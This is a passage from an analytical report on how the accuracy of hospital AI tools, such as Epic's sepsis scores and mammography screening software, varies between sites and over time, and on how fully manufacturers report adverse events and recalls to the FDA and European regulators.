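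*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes hospital-level figures, obtained from the researchers, that loosely fit this account. The two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis had the lowest AUROCs, 0.54 and 0.56, and the two with AUROCs of 0.72 had sepsis rates below 5%. But one hospital with a sepsis rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of only 0.60, while another with a rate of 8.2% had 0.70. A hospital's sepsis rate alone would not have predicted its AUROC well.

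### How much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis

Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's was unrelated to the hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. He explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics.

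That choice of starting point makes a model look more accurate than it is if the model also uses antibiotic orders as an input, as version 1 did. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics at noon, and the order raises the patient's score at 12:15. If the tester counts that score as a successful prediction, the model gets credit for detecting an infection the doctor already suspected. The Michigan team discarded scores from after the clinician had acted. In a later study at the same university, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when they kept only scores from before treatment. An AUROC of 0.47 means that among patients not yet treated, those with sepsis tended to score slightly lower than those without.

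In an independent 2023 test, Cull and colleagues identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and got an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, the top of Epic's range. That is good support for Singh's reading. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested it more directly in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under Medicare's definition for quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which is common in research, and 0.85 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's definition for surveillance.

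Changing the definition moved the AUROC by 0.09 for the same software and the same patients. If one hospital reported 0.94 and another 0.85, a buyer could mistake a difference in definitions for a difference in how well the score works at each hospital. Only studies that apply one definition everywhere can show how much accuracy depends on the hospital.

### Version 2 at four health systems

In 2022, Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model, which uses a different type of model and can be refitted to a health system's own patient records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had refitted it first. The study used the Sepsis-3 definition throughout. To make the systems comparable, it calculated the threshold at which the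 model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients flagged (calculated) | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

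Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site. Version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 at these four systems, and the spread between them fell from 0.19 to 0.10 with version 2. The shortfall against the vendor's figures also mostly disappeared, as Epic's own tests of version 2 gave 0.83 to 0.86 and only Michigan fell below that range, by 0.01. Dutta and colleagues also got a result in line with Epic's, using a model that Mass General Brigham had likewise trained on its own records. A better model that each site has fitted to its own patients seems to need less correction afterwards.

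The remaining differences matter to the people who answer the alerts. To catch the same share of sepsis cases, Michigan's staff would have to check about 19 patients in every 100 and MetroHealth's about 5. A nursing rota with ample staff for this work at MetroHealth would have far too few at Michigan. The ranking of the sites also depends on the measure. MetroHealth has the best AUROC, but Oregon has the highest positive predictive value, because sepsis is more than three times as common among its patients.

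Wong and colleagues think the score is better at spotting sepsis that starts outside the hospital, which staff usually see in the emergency department. At Emory, 72% of cases began outside the hospital, compared with 39% at Michigan. Routine laboratory practice also matters. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who became septic in that hour without one. That removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases and 10% of Emory's. Counting those patients as missed would cut Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42% and Emory's to about 54%. This is a harsh way to count, since some of them were already septic when they arrived and could not have been flagged early. But a hospital with a slow laboratory gets less from the score, and examining the model alone would not show this.

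The four systems switched on version 2 before the researchers measured it, so alerts may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that made patients count as septic. That would make the score look more accurate than it was. The sepsis rate did not rise after the switch, which suggests the effect was small.

### Copying another hospital's threshold

A small hospital with no data team might copy a larger neighbour's threshold, which the table shows is risky. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, the software would flag far fewer patients and sensitivity would drop well below the 60% it reaches at 14. The study doesn't give Michigan's sensitivity at 37, but it would be roughly 26% if the share of septic patients above a given score shrinks by the same proportion with each extra point. At that rate, Michigan would have caught about 350 of its 1,345 sepsis cases in the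 four months of the study instead of about 807, while its dashboard showed fewer alerts.

A threshold set too low is easier to notice than one set too high, because nurses would complain about the extra alerts within days, whereas nobody complains about alerts that never appear. If Emory lowered its threshold from 37 to Michigan's 14, it would catch more sepsis but also raise many more false alarms. Over two months, its hospitals saw 52,540 patients without sepsis and wrongly flagged about 3,150 of them. If specificity fell only to Michigan's 83%, that number would rise to about 8,900.

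A hospital can't rely on copying the threshold of a similar hospital. Michigan and Oregon are both large academic referral centres, yet one needed a threshold of 14 and the other 29. Emory, a group of six hospitals, and MetroHealth, a single safety-net hospital, could have used each other's thresholds with little harm. Each system had refitted the model, so a score of 30 no longer meant the same thing in two places. The scores also aren't probabilities, so a score of 30 doesn't mean a 30% chance of sepsis.

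Hospitals that use the unmodified product share one scale, so their results at a given threshold are easier to compare. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model without refitting it at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system in the Boston area. At 25, the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the score caught 62% of sepsis cases, and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, so Epic's starting point was reasonable there. But version 1 also had one scale, and its results at a threshold of 6 varied considerably. The alert appeared for 18% of patients at Michigan, while *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that it appeared for 5% of encounters at two Houston emergency departments in 2023.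 Much of that difference arises because the Houston figure includes emergency patients who went home the same day.

The Houston study also shows that measured accuracy depends on the time window. Over the whole hospital visit, 31% of patients with an alert had sepsis, but the figure was 7.6% when an alert counted as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours. Tuttle and colleagues found a similar gap at Tufts between two ways of calculating the AUROC. It was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or over the whole stay for patients who never developed it, and 0.62 when they judged the scores hour by hour, as a nurse would see them. That difference, within one health system, is larger than any in the table above. Hospitals comparing their results have to use the same time window and unit of counting, as well as the same definition of sepsis.

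### Epic's other tools

Sepsis could be a special case because doctors disagree so much about what it is. Patel and colleagues reviewed all of Epic's prediction tools that outsiders had tested, pooling 22 studies with more than 2.3 million patients. The table compares their pooled figures with Epic's and shows the lowest and highest results at individual sites or in separate patient groups.

| Tool | Epic's AUROC | Pooled AUROC | Lowest to highest |
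|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Sepsis score, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life tools performed worse than Epic reported, because the confidence intervals did not overlap. The tool for missed appointments fell further short than the readmission tool, but Epic gave no interval for it. The readmission result is weak evidence against the vendor. The pooled figure is only 0.03 below Epic's, and the lowest result came from 467 patients receiving antibiotics at home, whereas most of the other studies covered general inpatients. At Duke Raleigh Hospital, the readmission tool did better than Epic had reported.

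The end-of-life index has a similar problem because two of its three studies included only cancer patients. In the third, which included 215,731 older adults, the AUROC was 0.82, closer to Epic's 0.89 but still below it. Sensitivity again varied at the same threshold. At a score of 45, the index identified 63% of the patients with metastatic cancer who died within the year and 23% of the older adults who did.

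On average, the accuracy of the deterioration index, which warns that a patient may need intensive care or may die, matched Epic's figure almost exactly. Yet in a single study of seven hospitals at Yale New Haven, AUROCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.85, so the national figure would not have shown a manager at the weakest hospital how accurate the index was there. But in a study of two very different health systems in Michigan, a university hospital and Hurley Medical Center, the AUROC was 0.83 at both.

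Patel and colleagues stress that at least 93% of the variation between results for each tool went beyond what chance would produce. The range of results is a better guide to how much accuracy differs, because with tens of thousands of patients per hospital, chance produces almost no variation and even trivial differences push the percentage close to 100. For the deterioration index, that range is moderate once studies of patients with COVID-19 are excluded. Patel and colleagues also suspect that studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published, which would make the pooled figures too high.

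### Differences inside a health system

The hospital may not be the right unit to track. Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals, the same number as in the study of version 1, shared one locally trained model. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.88 at the academic centres, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at two critical access hospitals, a federal category for very small, rural-type hospitals. Because they grouped the hospitals by type, their results could hide poor performance at one community hospital, but they show no sign of the wide spread found with version 1.

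Accuracy varied more between wards than between hospitals. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly every patient is already very ill. A health system with one data team might learn more by splitting its results by ward than by hospital. It would still need to watch the number of alerts at each hospital, because sepsis was about four times as common at the academic centres as at the critical access hospitals, and a higher share of alerts would be false where sepsis is rarer.

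### Accuracy over time

All of these comparisons are between places, so they don't show whether a hospital that checked its sepsis score carefully in its first month needs to check it again. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC each week from mid-March to the end of August 2024, while Epic's model and the hospitals' settings stayed the same, and detected no drift. Five and a half months is short, though the model was trained on patients from early 2023 and was still accurate a year later. At Michigan, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2021 study and 0.62 in the later one, so its accuracy was poor but consistent.

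The clearest case of a sudden change comes from breast screening in Scotland. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (De Vries et al., 2023) tested a commercial product called Mia on 55,916 past screens from the Aberdeen area's programme. Mia scores each mammogram from 0 to 1, and the programme would recall a woman for more tests if her score passed the threshold. At the vendor's threshold, Mia would have recalled 48% of women, compared with the 5% recalled by the service's own readers.

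The vendor then calculated a new threshold from local screens, which uncovered a second problem. Mia's recall rate jumped on a different date for each of four X-ray machines. The researchers found from data stored with the images that the jumps followed an update to the machines' software, while the vendor had not changed Mia. Mia would have recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women in a given month before the update, and between 23.8% and 38.6% after it. The first human reader's monthly recall rate stayed between 2.5% and 7.9% after the update, so the radiology staff had no reason to suspect that the images had changed in a way that mattered.

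With the vendor's original threshold, Mia would have recalled 48% of women over three years of screens. With separate thresholds for the old and new machine software, its recall rate fell to 13.0%, and it would have caught 91% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 86% for the first human reader. Mia had ranked patients well all along, with an AUROC of 0.95 on the same three years of screens. A programme that monitored only the AUROC would probably have missed the fault, while one that counted recalls each month would have seen it without knowing which women had cancer. Fixing the fault was harder than detecting it, because the vendor needed thousands of local screens with known outcomes, plus 35 extra cancers from after the software update.

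The study covered one product at one centre, and no patient's care depended on the result. But Google's researchers, working with several NHS trusts, later found a similar problem with Google's own system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system performed consistently on 115,973 women screened at five English services in 2015 and 2016, except on those scanned with a newer Hologic X-ray model, the same one that Aberdeen used. The system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on that model, compared with 6.3% on the older Hologic model.

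The team then ran the system silently at 12 screening sites in London in 2023, with a threshold set on the older images. Its AUROC for each breast was 0.98, the same as in the earlier data. Its recall rate was 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, two to three times the human readers' rate. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, which lowered the recall rates to 6.7% and 10%. Google had an interest in showing that its system worked well at new sites, which makes the admission that the threshold needed resetting more believable.

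Other hospitals are likely to have this problem. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) covered 498 X-ray systems, most of those in the UK breast screening programme, and found that image-processing versions and settings differed between sites and changed over time. It did not test any AI on the images, so it shows how often these conditions vary but not how often accuracy suffers. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) provides some evidence on accuracy. It tested one algorithm on images from three types of machine and found that using a separate threshold for each type cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

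In the Boston and London studies and at Michigan, the software's ability to rank patients held up over time, but the number of patients it flagged changed. In the two breast screening studies, that number changed because the images had changed. The evidence covers a handful of products, and most of the follow-up periods were too short to catch a slow decline. Large academic groups did the work, and hospitals that never checked a product after buying it won't have published anything.

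### One check or continuous tracking

The evidence that accuracy differs between hospitals is strong enough to justify testing a model at each hospital, or at least in each group of hospitals that shares patients and a model, before anyone acts on its alerts. The evidence that accuracy changes over time also justifies checking it again when the scanner, laboratory or software changes, and keeping a running count of flags in between. The evidence is much weaker for the more expensive practice of recalculating sensitivity against confirmed diagnoses every year at every hospital. Learning how often accuracy drifts without a visible cause would require following a few dozen hospitals for several years with one method, which nobody has done.

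Hospitals also differ in how precisely they can measure a score's accuracy. The two critical access hospitals in Boston's Mass General Brigham system had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months, which put the score's AUROC between 0.86 and 0.92. One of them alone would have had about 50 cases and a range of roughly 0.85 to 0.93. Half a year of records would have been enough for one hospital to tell a good score from one as poor as version 1, but not to set a threshold with confidence. If sensitivity measured on 50 cases is 60%, the true figure could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%.

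Such a hospital can't easily refit the model either. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters, which each of these two hospitals would need nearly three years to collect at the rate they saw patients. The two hospitals got a well-fitted model because they belong to a large system. An independent hospital of the same size would have to stay on version 1 or use Epic's standard version, which outsiders have tested at few places other than Tufts. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1, slightly more than had moved to version 2.

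Lower-than-expected accuracy isn't enough to decide whether to keep a product. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes a commercial sepsis alert in two children's emergency departments, where its accuracy was below the vendor's figures. After the alert went live, children with sepsis got intravenous fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average, and antibiotics perhaps 10 minutes sooner. Deaths fell from 6% to 4%, though this could have been due to chance. Staff held a quick team discussion whenever the alert fired, which may have helped as much as the prediction. A hospital that tracked only the alert's accuracy would have had grounds to switch it off and would have missed the faster treatment.

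## Whether legal duties on manufacturers produce complete reports

A hospital that measures how well its AI product performs can act on the result without telling anyone else, so the FDA and the next buyer depend largely on the adverse event reports that manufacturers must file. Device companies cite this reporting duty when they argue against new requirements. The duty can protect patients only if manufacturers learn of errors and report them.

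### From a missed bleed to a report

The imaginary hospital's image reader misses 30 of 300 bleeds in a year. Suppose radiologists catch 27 of the 30 during their usual reading, and the other three patients go home with undetected bleeds. One comes back two days later, badly hurt. That case is the most likely of the 30 misses to be reported, but it can still get lost at several steps before a report is made.

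Someone has to notice that the software missed a bleed before anyone can report it. If the patient goes to a different hospital, the doctors there may never look at the first scan. If she returns to the same one, a doctor who checks will find a radiologist's report saying there was no bleed, and will probably conclude that the radiologist made a mistake. A ward doctor has little reason to open the log that holds the software's output. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the protocol for a systematic review, lists failure to connect an event with a device among the causes of under-reporting.

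The hospital then has to judge whether the software may have contributed to the injury. The vendor can point out that a radiologist read the scan, but radiologists read flagged scans sooner and perhaps more carefully, so the missing flag may have contributed. A conscientious risk manager could decide either way.

Staff often don't report an adverse event even when they blame a device for it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (2026) pooled surveys of health professionals about medical devices in general. About 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The surveys differed widely, so these averages are rough, but they suggest that more than half of those who had seen an event had never reported one.

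*Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* describes a survey of about 245 US doctors. Two-thirds said they would probably report a drug or device problem to the FDA, but only half thought the average colleague in their specialty would. The answer about colleagues is probably more accurate. The usual reasons for not reporting were not knowing how, not having time and not knowing that they should. More doctors (85%) said they would tell their own health system, so some problems may go no further than the hospital's internal records.

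If the hospital does tell the vendor, the vendor investigates, decides whether the event meets the legal test and has 30 days to file. Cases can be lost at each of five steps: noticing the miss, linking it to the software, judging it reportable, telling the vendor and filing. If 80% of cases passed each step, about a third would reach the FDA. If half passed each step, only about 3% would.

The other 29 misses are even less likely to reach the FDA, because hospitals have no duty to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. The vendor may have such a duty, but only for malfunctions it hears about.

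### Whether an expected error is a malfunction

A vendor that learns its product missed a finding may decide that the miss wasn't a malfunction. The FDA's reporting rule defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications, including the claims on the label, or otherwise to perform as intended. A vendor that advertises 90% sensitivity for bleeds has told buyers to expect the product to miss one in ten, so it can argue that a miss is consistent with the product working as described.

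*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes why adverse event reports can miss errors in risk scores. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can say that the device malfunctioned, because it also implied a 20% chance that the patient was healthy. If it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong. But that error is visible only across the whole group, and an adverse event report describes one patient.

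The regulatory consultancy Hardian Health argues in *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* that a missed cancer should surely count as a mandatory reporting event, since the patient could be seriously harmed or die.

A manufacturer's duty to report depends partly on whether anyone was hurt. If a patient dies or suffers a serious injury, the manufacturer must report it whenever the device may have contributed, even if the device did not malfunction. A published error rate does not remove that duty. The vendor has a stronger argument for not reporting the 27 bleeds that its product missed but radiologists caught, since each miss is consistent with the label and did no serious harm. Requiring a report for every such miss would also overwhelm the FDA with reports showing only that a product with 90% sensitivity misses 10% of bleeds.

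A product whose sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% no longer meets its label's claim, but someone has to count the misses to prove it. A hospital with 300 bleeds a year would have about 60 misses, too many to plausibly be chance if sensitivity were still 90%. A hospital with 30 bleeds a year would have about six misses instead of three, but a product that still met its label would miss six or more in about one year out of 14.

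Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every quarter on substantial changes to a product's training data or conditions of use, and check whether similar patients get similar results. Hardian Health suggests that hospitals audit their AI products and report the errors in aggregate. Aggregate reports suit this problem better than reports on single patients. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that the quarterly reports they suggest would miss any change in a hospital's patients or equipment that the manufacturer didn't know about.

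Many products have no public error rate to compare observed errors with. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023. Only 24% gave a sensitivity, 22% a specificity and 6% a positive predictive value. The FDA has more data than it publishes, and a user manual may contain more, but a doctor reading the summary usually couldn't tell whether a product's misses were within the expected range.

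The summaries also contain little safety information. Lin and colleagues found no safety assessment results for 496 of the devices (72%), and only 42 summaries listed any potential risk to health. The share with a safety assessment fell from 37% for devices cleared before 2021 to 13% for later ones. Many of the reported assessments cover matters such as electrical safety and software verification, from which a hospital could not learn how often an image reader misses a bleed.

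### What the FDA's database contains

Babic and colleagues describe their study as the first systematic assessment of how the FDA monitors AI devices after sale. From about 950 AI devices, they built a final data set of 823 cleared from 2010 to 2023, with 943 reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database. Manufacturers and others had classified 91% of the reports as malfunctions, 9% as injuries and two as deaths.

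Most reports concerned a handful of products. A bioMérieux system that identifies bacteria and other microbes accounted for 319, mostly misidentifications, and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor for 275. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their table contradicts the 98% figure. The four product categories with the most reports have 776 of the 943, or 82%, and four devices can't have more reports than those four categories combined. The reports are still very concentrated, but it is doubtful that they are more concentrated than those for devices without AI.

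The two products differ from an image reader because a patient can call the company about a glucose reading that looks wrong, and a laboratory can repeat a test. Radiology triage software, the category that would include the imaginary hospital's product, had two reports in 14 years.

Many reports leave out basic facts. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, which a reader would need to tell a fault at one hospital from a fault everywhere. The date was missing in 32% and the reporter's occupation in 30%, compared with 22% and 13% for medical devices overall. Babic and colleagues also say that 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, though their counts give 65%. Manufacturers can't always fill the gaps. DarioHealth noted in one report that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

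Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, looked for the AI's role in 429 reports on AI devices. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI. Another 148 (35%) did not contain enough information to tell, so those reports could not be used to study errors by the algorithm.

Some of the entries overstate the harm. Both deaths in Babic's data involved users of the DarioHealth monitor whose families called the company. One family made clear that the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other case nothing indicated that the device had played a part. Babic and colleagues also object to an "injury" report from HeartFlow, whose software estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans. A patient with a negative result later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment, and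 the company traced the false negative to an analyst's mistake. This objection is weaker because the reporting rule lists user error among the ways a device can contribute to an injury.

The number of reports can also be smaller than the number of events, because a single entry may cover many. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that for some types of device the FDA accepts grouped summaries of certain malfunctions instead of individual reports. That option was open for 552 of the 903 AI devices in the study.

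### Reports that arrive late

The best evidence on late filing covers medical devices of all kinds. Everhart and colleagues (2025) analysed 4.4 million reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. They compared the date each manufacturer said it learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 71% of reports arrived within the required 30 days, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates.

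About 600,000 reports were definitely late, including 1,004 about deaths. The press release opens with a figure of more than 1.2 million, but that includes the 685,000 reports with unusable dates, some of which may have been on time. Among reports with usable dates, 22% of those about the highest-risk devices were late, compared with 7% for the lowest-risk devices.

If a report about the imaginary hospital's image reader arrived six months late, the hospital would have run about 5,000 more head scans through the product in the meantime. We don't know whether AI vendors file late, because three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, and many of the devices were products such as infusion pumps and glucose monitors. That concentration should make enforcement easier, and the researchers recommended more active enforcement, MedTech Dive reported.

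The study could only measure delays in reports that manufacturers eventually filed. It also relied on manufacturers' own dates, so a company that recorded a later date than the true one would have appeared to report on time.

### Recalls without reports

Recalls are a check on the database, because a company that recalls a product has acknowledged a fault. If most faults were reported, most recalled products would have at least one report.

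Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices by August 2024. For each device, they searched MAUDE for reports and regulators' websites in 18 European countries for safety notices, in which manufacturers tell customers about a correction. They found neither for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Lin and colleagues similarly found no adverse event report for 26 of the 40 recalled devices in their sample.

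The industry can reasonably reply that a company may find a fault in its own testing and correct it before anyone is hurt, which is the purpose of the quality rules, so a recall need not involve a reportable event. We can't tell from the recall data how many of the 22 cases were like this. Either way, a hospital that searched only MAUDE would have found no report on about two-thirds of the recalled products, because some of them appeared only in the European notices.

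Ren and colleagues list 25 AI devices that had a European safety notice but no report in MAUDE, the US adverse event database. Companies had recalled seven of them. A safety notice can concern something as minor as a labelling error, but some manufacturers had told European customers about a problem while MAUDE contained nothing about the same product.

Some of the recalls were for problems other than accuracy. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 182 recalls of 60 devices among the 950 on the FDA's list. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, but that category is broad. Lin and colleagues give an example for each recalled device in their sample, including flipped images, scans that came up under the wrong patient and systems that would not start. Only one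 example is simply a product whose sensitivity was too low.

Lee and colleagues found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. In their study, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren and colleagues found a weaker association. They estimated that devices with missing information about clinical studies had a 39% higher recall rate, but their data were also compatible with no difference or with a rate more than three times as high.

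Publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices in Lee's study and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors leads to hasty launches. But large companies tend to have more customers to notice faults and more staff to record them, so better detection could explain part of the difference. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

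### Products with no reports at all

In 2026 Hardian Health searched for reports and recalls of stand-alone AI software, meaning products that are not part of a machine. It found ten product categories, covering 244 authorised devices, with no reports or recalls. The devices include 83 that flag urgent scans and 32 that help find or diagnose suspected cancers. Hardian Health sells regulatory advice, so it benefits if vendors worry about their monitoring, but anyone can repeat the search.

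Hardian's count of zero is slightly too low, because Babic and colleagues list one malfunction and one injury for triage software, which is among Hardian's ten categories. Two reports on 83 products are still very few. If only one hospital used each product, and each product missed as many cases as the imaginary hospital's reader does, together they would miss about 2,500 cases a year.

HeartFlow's product category, by contrast, had 137 reports. Hardian Health says HeartFlow regularly reviews its own results and tells the FDA about problems, including possible false negatives. The maker of RayStation, a radiotherapy planning system, reported small issues more than 90 times and resolved them without a recall. As with published sensitivity figures, a vendor that looks for errors can appear worse than one that waits for complaints.

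A long list of reports doesn't prove that a vendor is careful. Many of DarioHealth's 275 reports involve user errors, such as using expired test strips, and Babic and colleagues decline to judge the product's quality from the count.

Reports may be rare because harm is rare. Radiologists still read every scan when they use triage software, so most of its misses delay a diagnosis rather than prevent one. Ren and colleagues found recalls for only 2% of stand-alone AI products, compared with 12% of those combined with hardware, which can also break or overheat. A vendor might go years without a missed flag causing a serious injury.

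The number of reports can't confirm that reporting is complete, because it depends heavily on how visible an error is. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes a navigation system for sinus surgery whose maker added AI in 2021. In about three years on the market before that, the device had drawn eight unconfirmed reports, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. That is more than all triage software has had. A surgeon can see when an instrument isn't where the screen shows it, whereas a radiologist who finds an unflagged bleed reports the bleed but not the software's failure to flag it.

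Reports on stand-alone software were already rare in the database before the recent growth in AI products. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 5.1 million reports on all devices from 2015 to 2019, of which 215 were on stand-alone software, with or without AI.

An empty record is therefore weak evidence that a product causes little harm. To measure how complete the reports are, someone would have to take a few hundred known misses at several hospitals, follow each patient's outcome and count how many of the serious injuries were reported to the FDA.

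### What Dutch inspectors found under Europe's stricter rules

EU law requires manufacturers to collect data actively and set thresholds for action, so post-market surveillance there should depend less on complaints. The Dutch Health and Youth Care Inspectorate (IGJ) tested this by visiting 13 manufacturers in 2023 and 2024, and its *Call to medical device manufacturers* (2024) reports that none met the surveillance requirements.

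Only a little more than half of the companies had a surveillance plan. Some plans were so incomplete that the inspectors treated them as non-existent. More than half of the companies had no clear procedure for collecting information proactively. All of them said they regularly gathered information from customers or other sources, but often without deciding what they wanted to know or how they would analyse it.

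Only a few surveillance plans set indicators or thresholds that would trigger action. Without a threshold, the vendor of an AI image reader would have no agreed level of sensitivity below which it had to investigate. Many companies also confused surveillance with the duty to report individual incidents, so the European law had changed their work less than its text suggests.

The inspectorate did not single out AI, so its results may not apply to AI manufacturers. It mainly visited small and medium-sized companies that made the lowest-risk devices, software or older diagnostic tests due to move into a higher risk class. A company selling an AI image reader normally needs approval from a notified body, which checks its documents. IGJ observed that companies without such checks often lack experience of surveillance. The sample was also small. Even if the 13 companies had been chosen at random,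 finding none that complied would be compatible with about a fifth of all manufacturers complying.

Companies that missed any part of the requirements were also counted as failing. Most companies had built surveillance into their quality systems, and most had written some sort of surveillance report. They were weak at detecting problems, but whenever they concluded that a design, label or set of instructions needed to change, they changed it.

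IGJ found in follow-up inspections that manufacturers could comply with the rules when they gave compliance enough attention. That is encouraging for supporters of stricter duties, provided there is funding for inspections. The companies told IGJ that cost and time were significant obstacles, particularly for smaller firms, and that the new regulations sometimes contributed to decisions to stop selling a device.

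## Whether a vendor can see if its product was right

The Dutch inspectors criticised manufacturers for not setting thresholds that would trigger an investigation. But a vendor cannot tell whether a product has crossed a threshold without comparing the product's outputs with the patients' diagnoses. Many vendors have the outputs but not the diagnoses, and some have neither.

### What reaches the vendor

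If a hospital installs an AI image reader on a server in its own building, the scans never leave the hospital, and the vendor may learn only which version is running, how often it crashes, and whatever cases the staff choose to send. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* describes a similar test system built by a large UK teaching hospital. The system removes patients' identities from scans, keeps the scans on site, and can run several vendors' products on them. It uses software from Newton's Tree, the company behind FAMOS.

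Other products run in the vendor's cloud, where the hospital sends each scan and gets back a result. *Clinical AI in Radiology* gives Viz.ai, RapidAI and Aidoc as examples. Such a vendor handles the input and output for every patient at every customer. If its contracts let it keep this data, it can count flags by hospital, read the scanner's make from the image file and notice when a site's images start to look different. But the radiologist writes the report later, in another system, and the vendor does not receive it.

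A score built into the patient record system, like Epic's sepsis score, is the easiest to check because the vital signs, the score and the discharge diagnosis are in the same database. But the records belong to the hospital's patients, and the vendor needs the hospital's agreement to analyse them. A smaller vendor whose product connects to the record system may receive only the fields its model uses, such as the latest laboratory results.

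Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues (2025) write in *Practical Use of LLMs to Adjudicate Radiology Reports to Assess Performance* that most commercial vendors of image-reading software give customers limited data for evaluating local performance. If the vendor has the log of flags and the hospital has the diagnoses, neither can calculate sensitivity alone.

### Privacy law, contracts and separate records

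Privacy law is a fairly weak explanation for this gap in the United States. The federal privacy rule under HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996) lets a hospital give identifiable data to a company responsible for an FDA-regulated product without asking the patient, for purposes that include post-market surveillance. The hospital must share no more than the purpose requires. However, the rule does not require it to share anything, so a cautious hospital can refuse. The permission also doesn't cover products the FDA does not regulate, such as most note-writing tools, whose vendors depend on what their service contracts allow.

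A hospital can instead remove patients' identities from the data so that the rule no longer applies. The simplest method removes 18 kinds of identifier, including all dates more precise than the year. A vendor that knows only that a scan took place in 2026 can't tell whether sensitivity fell after its March update. Hospitals can keep more detail if a statistical expert certifies that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, but the certification costs money.

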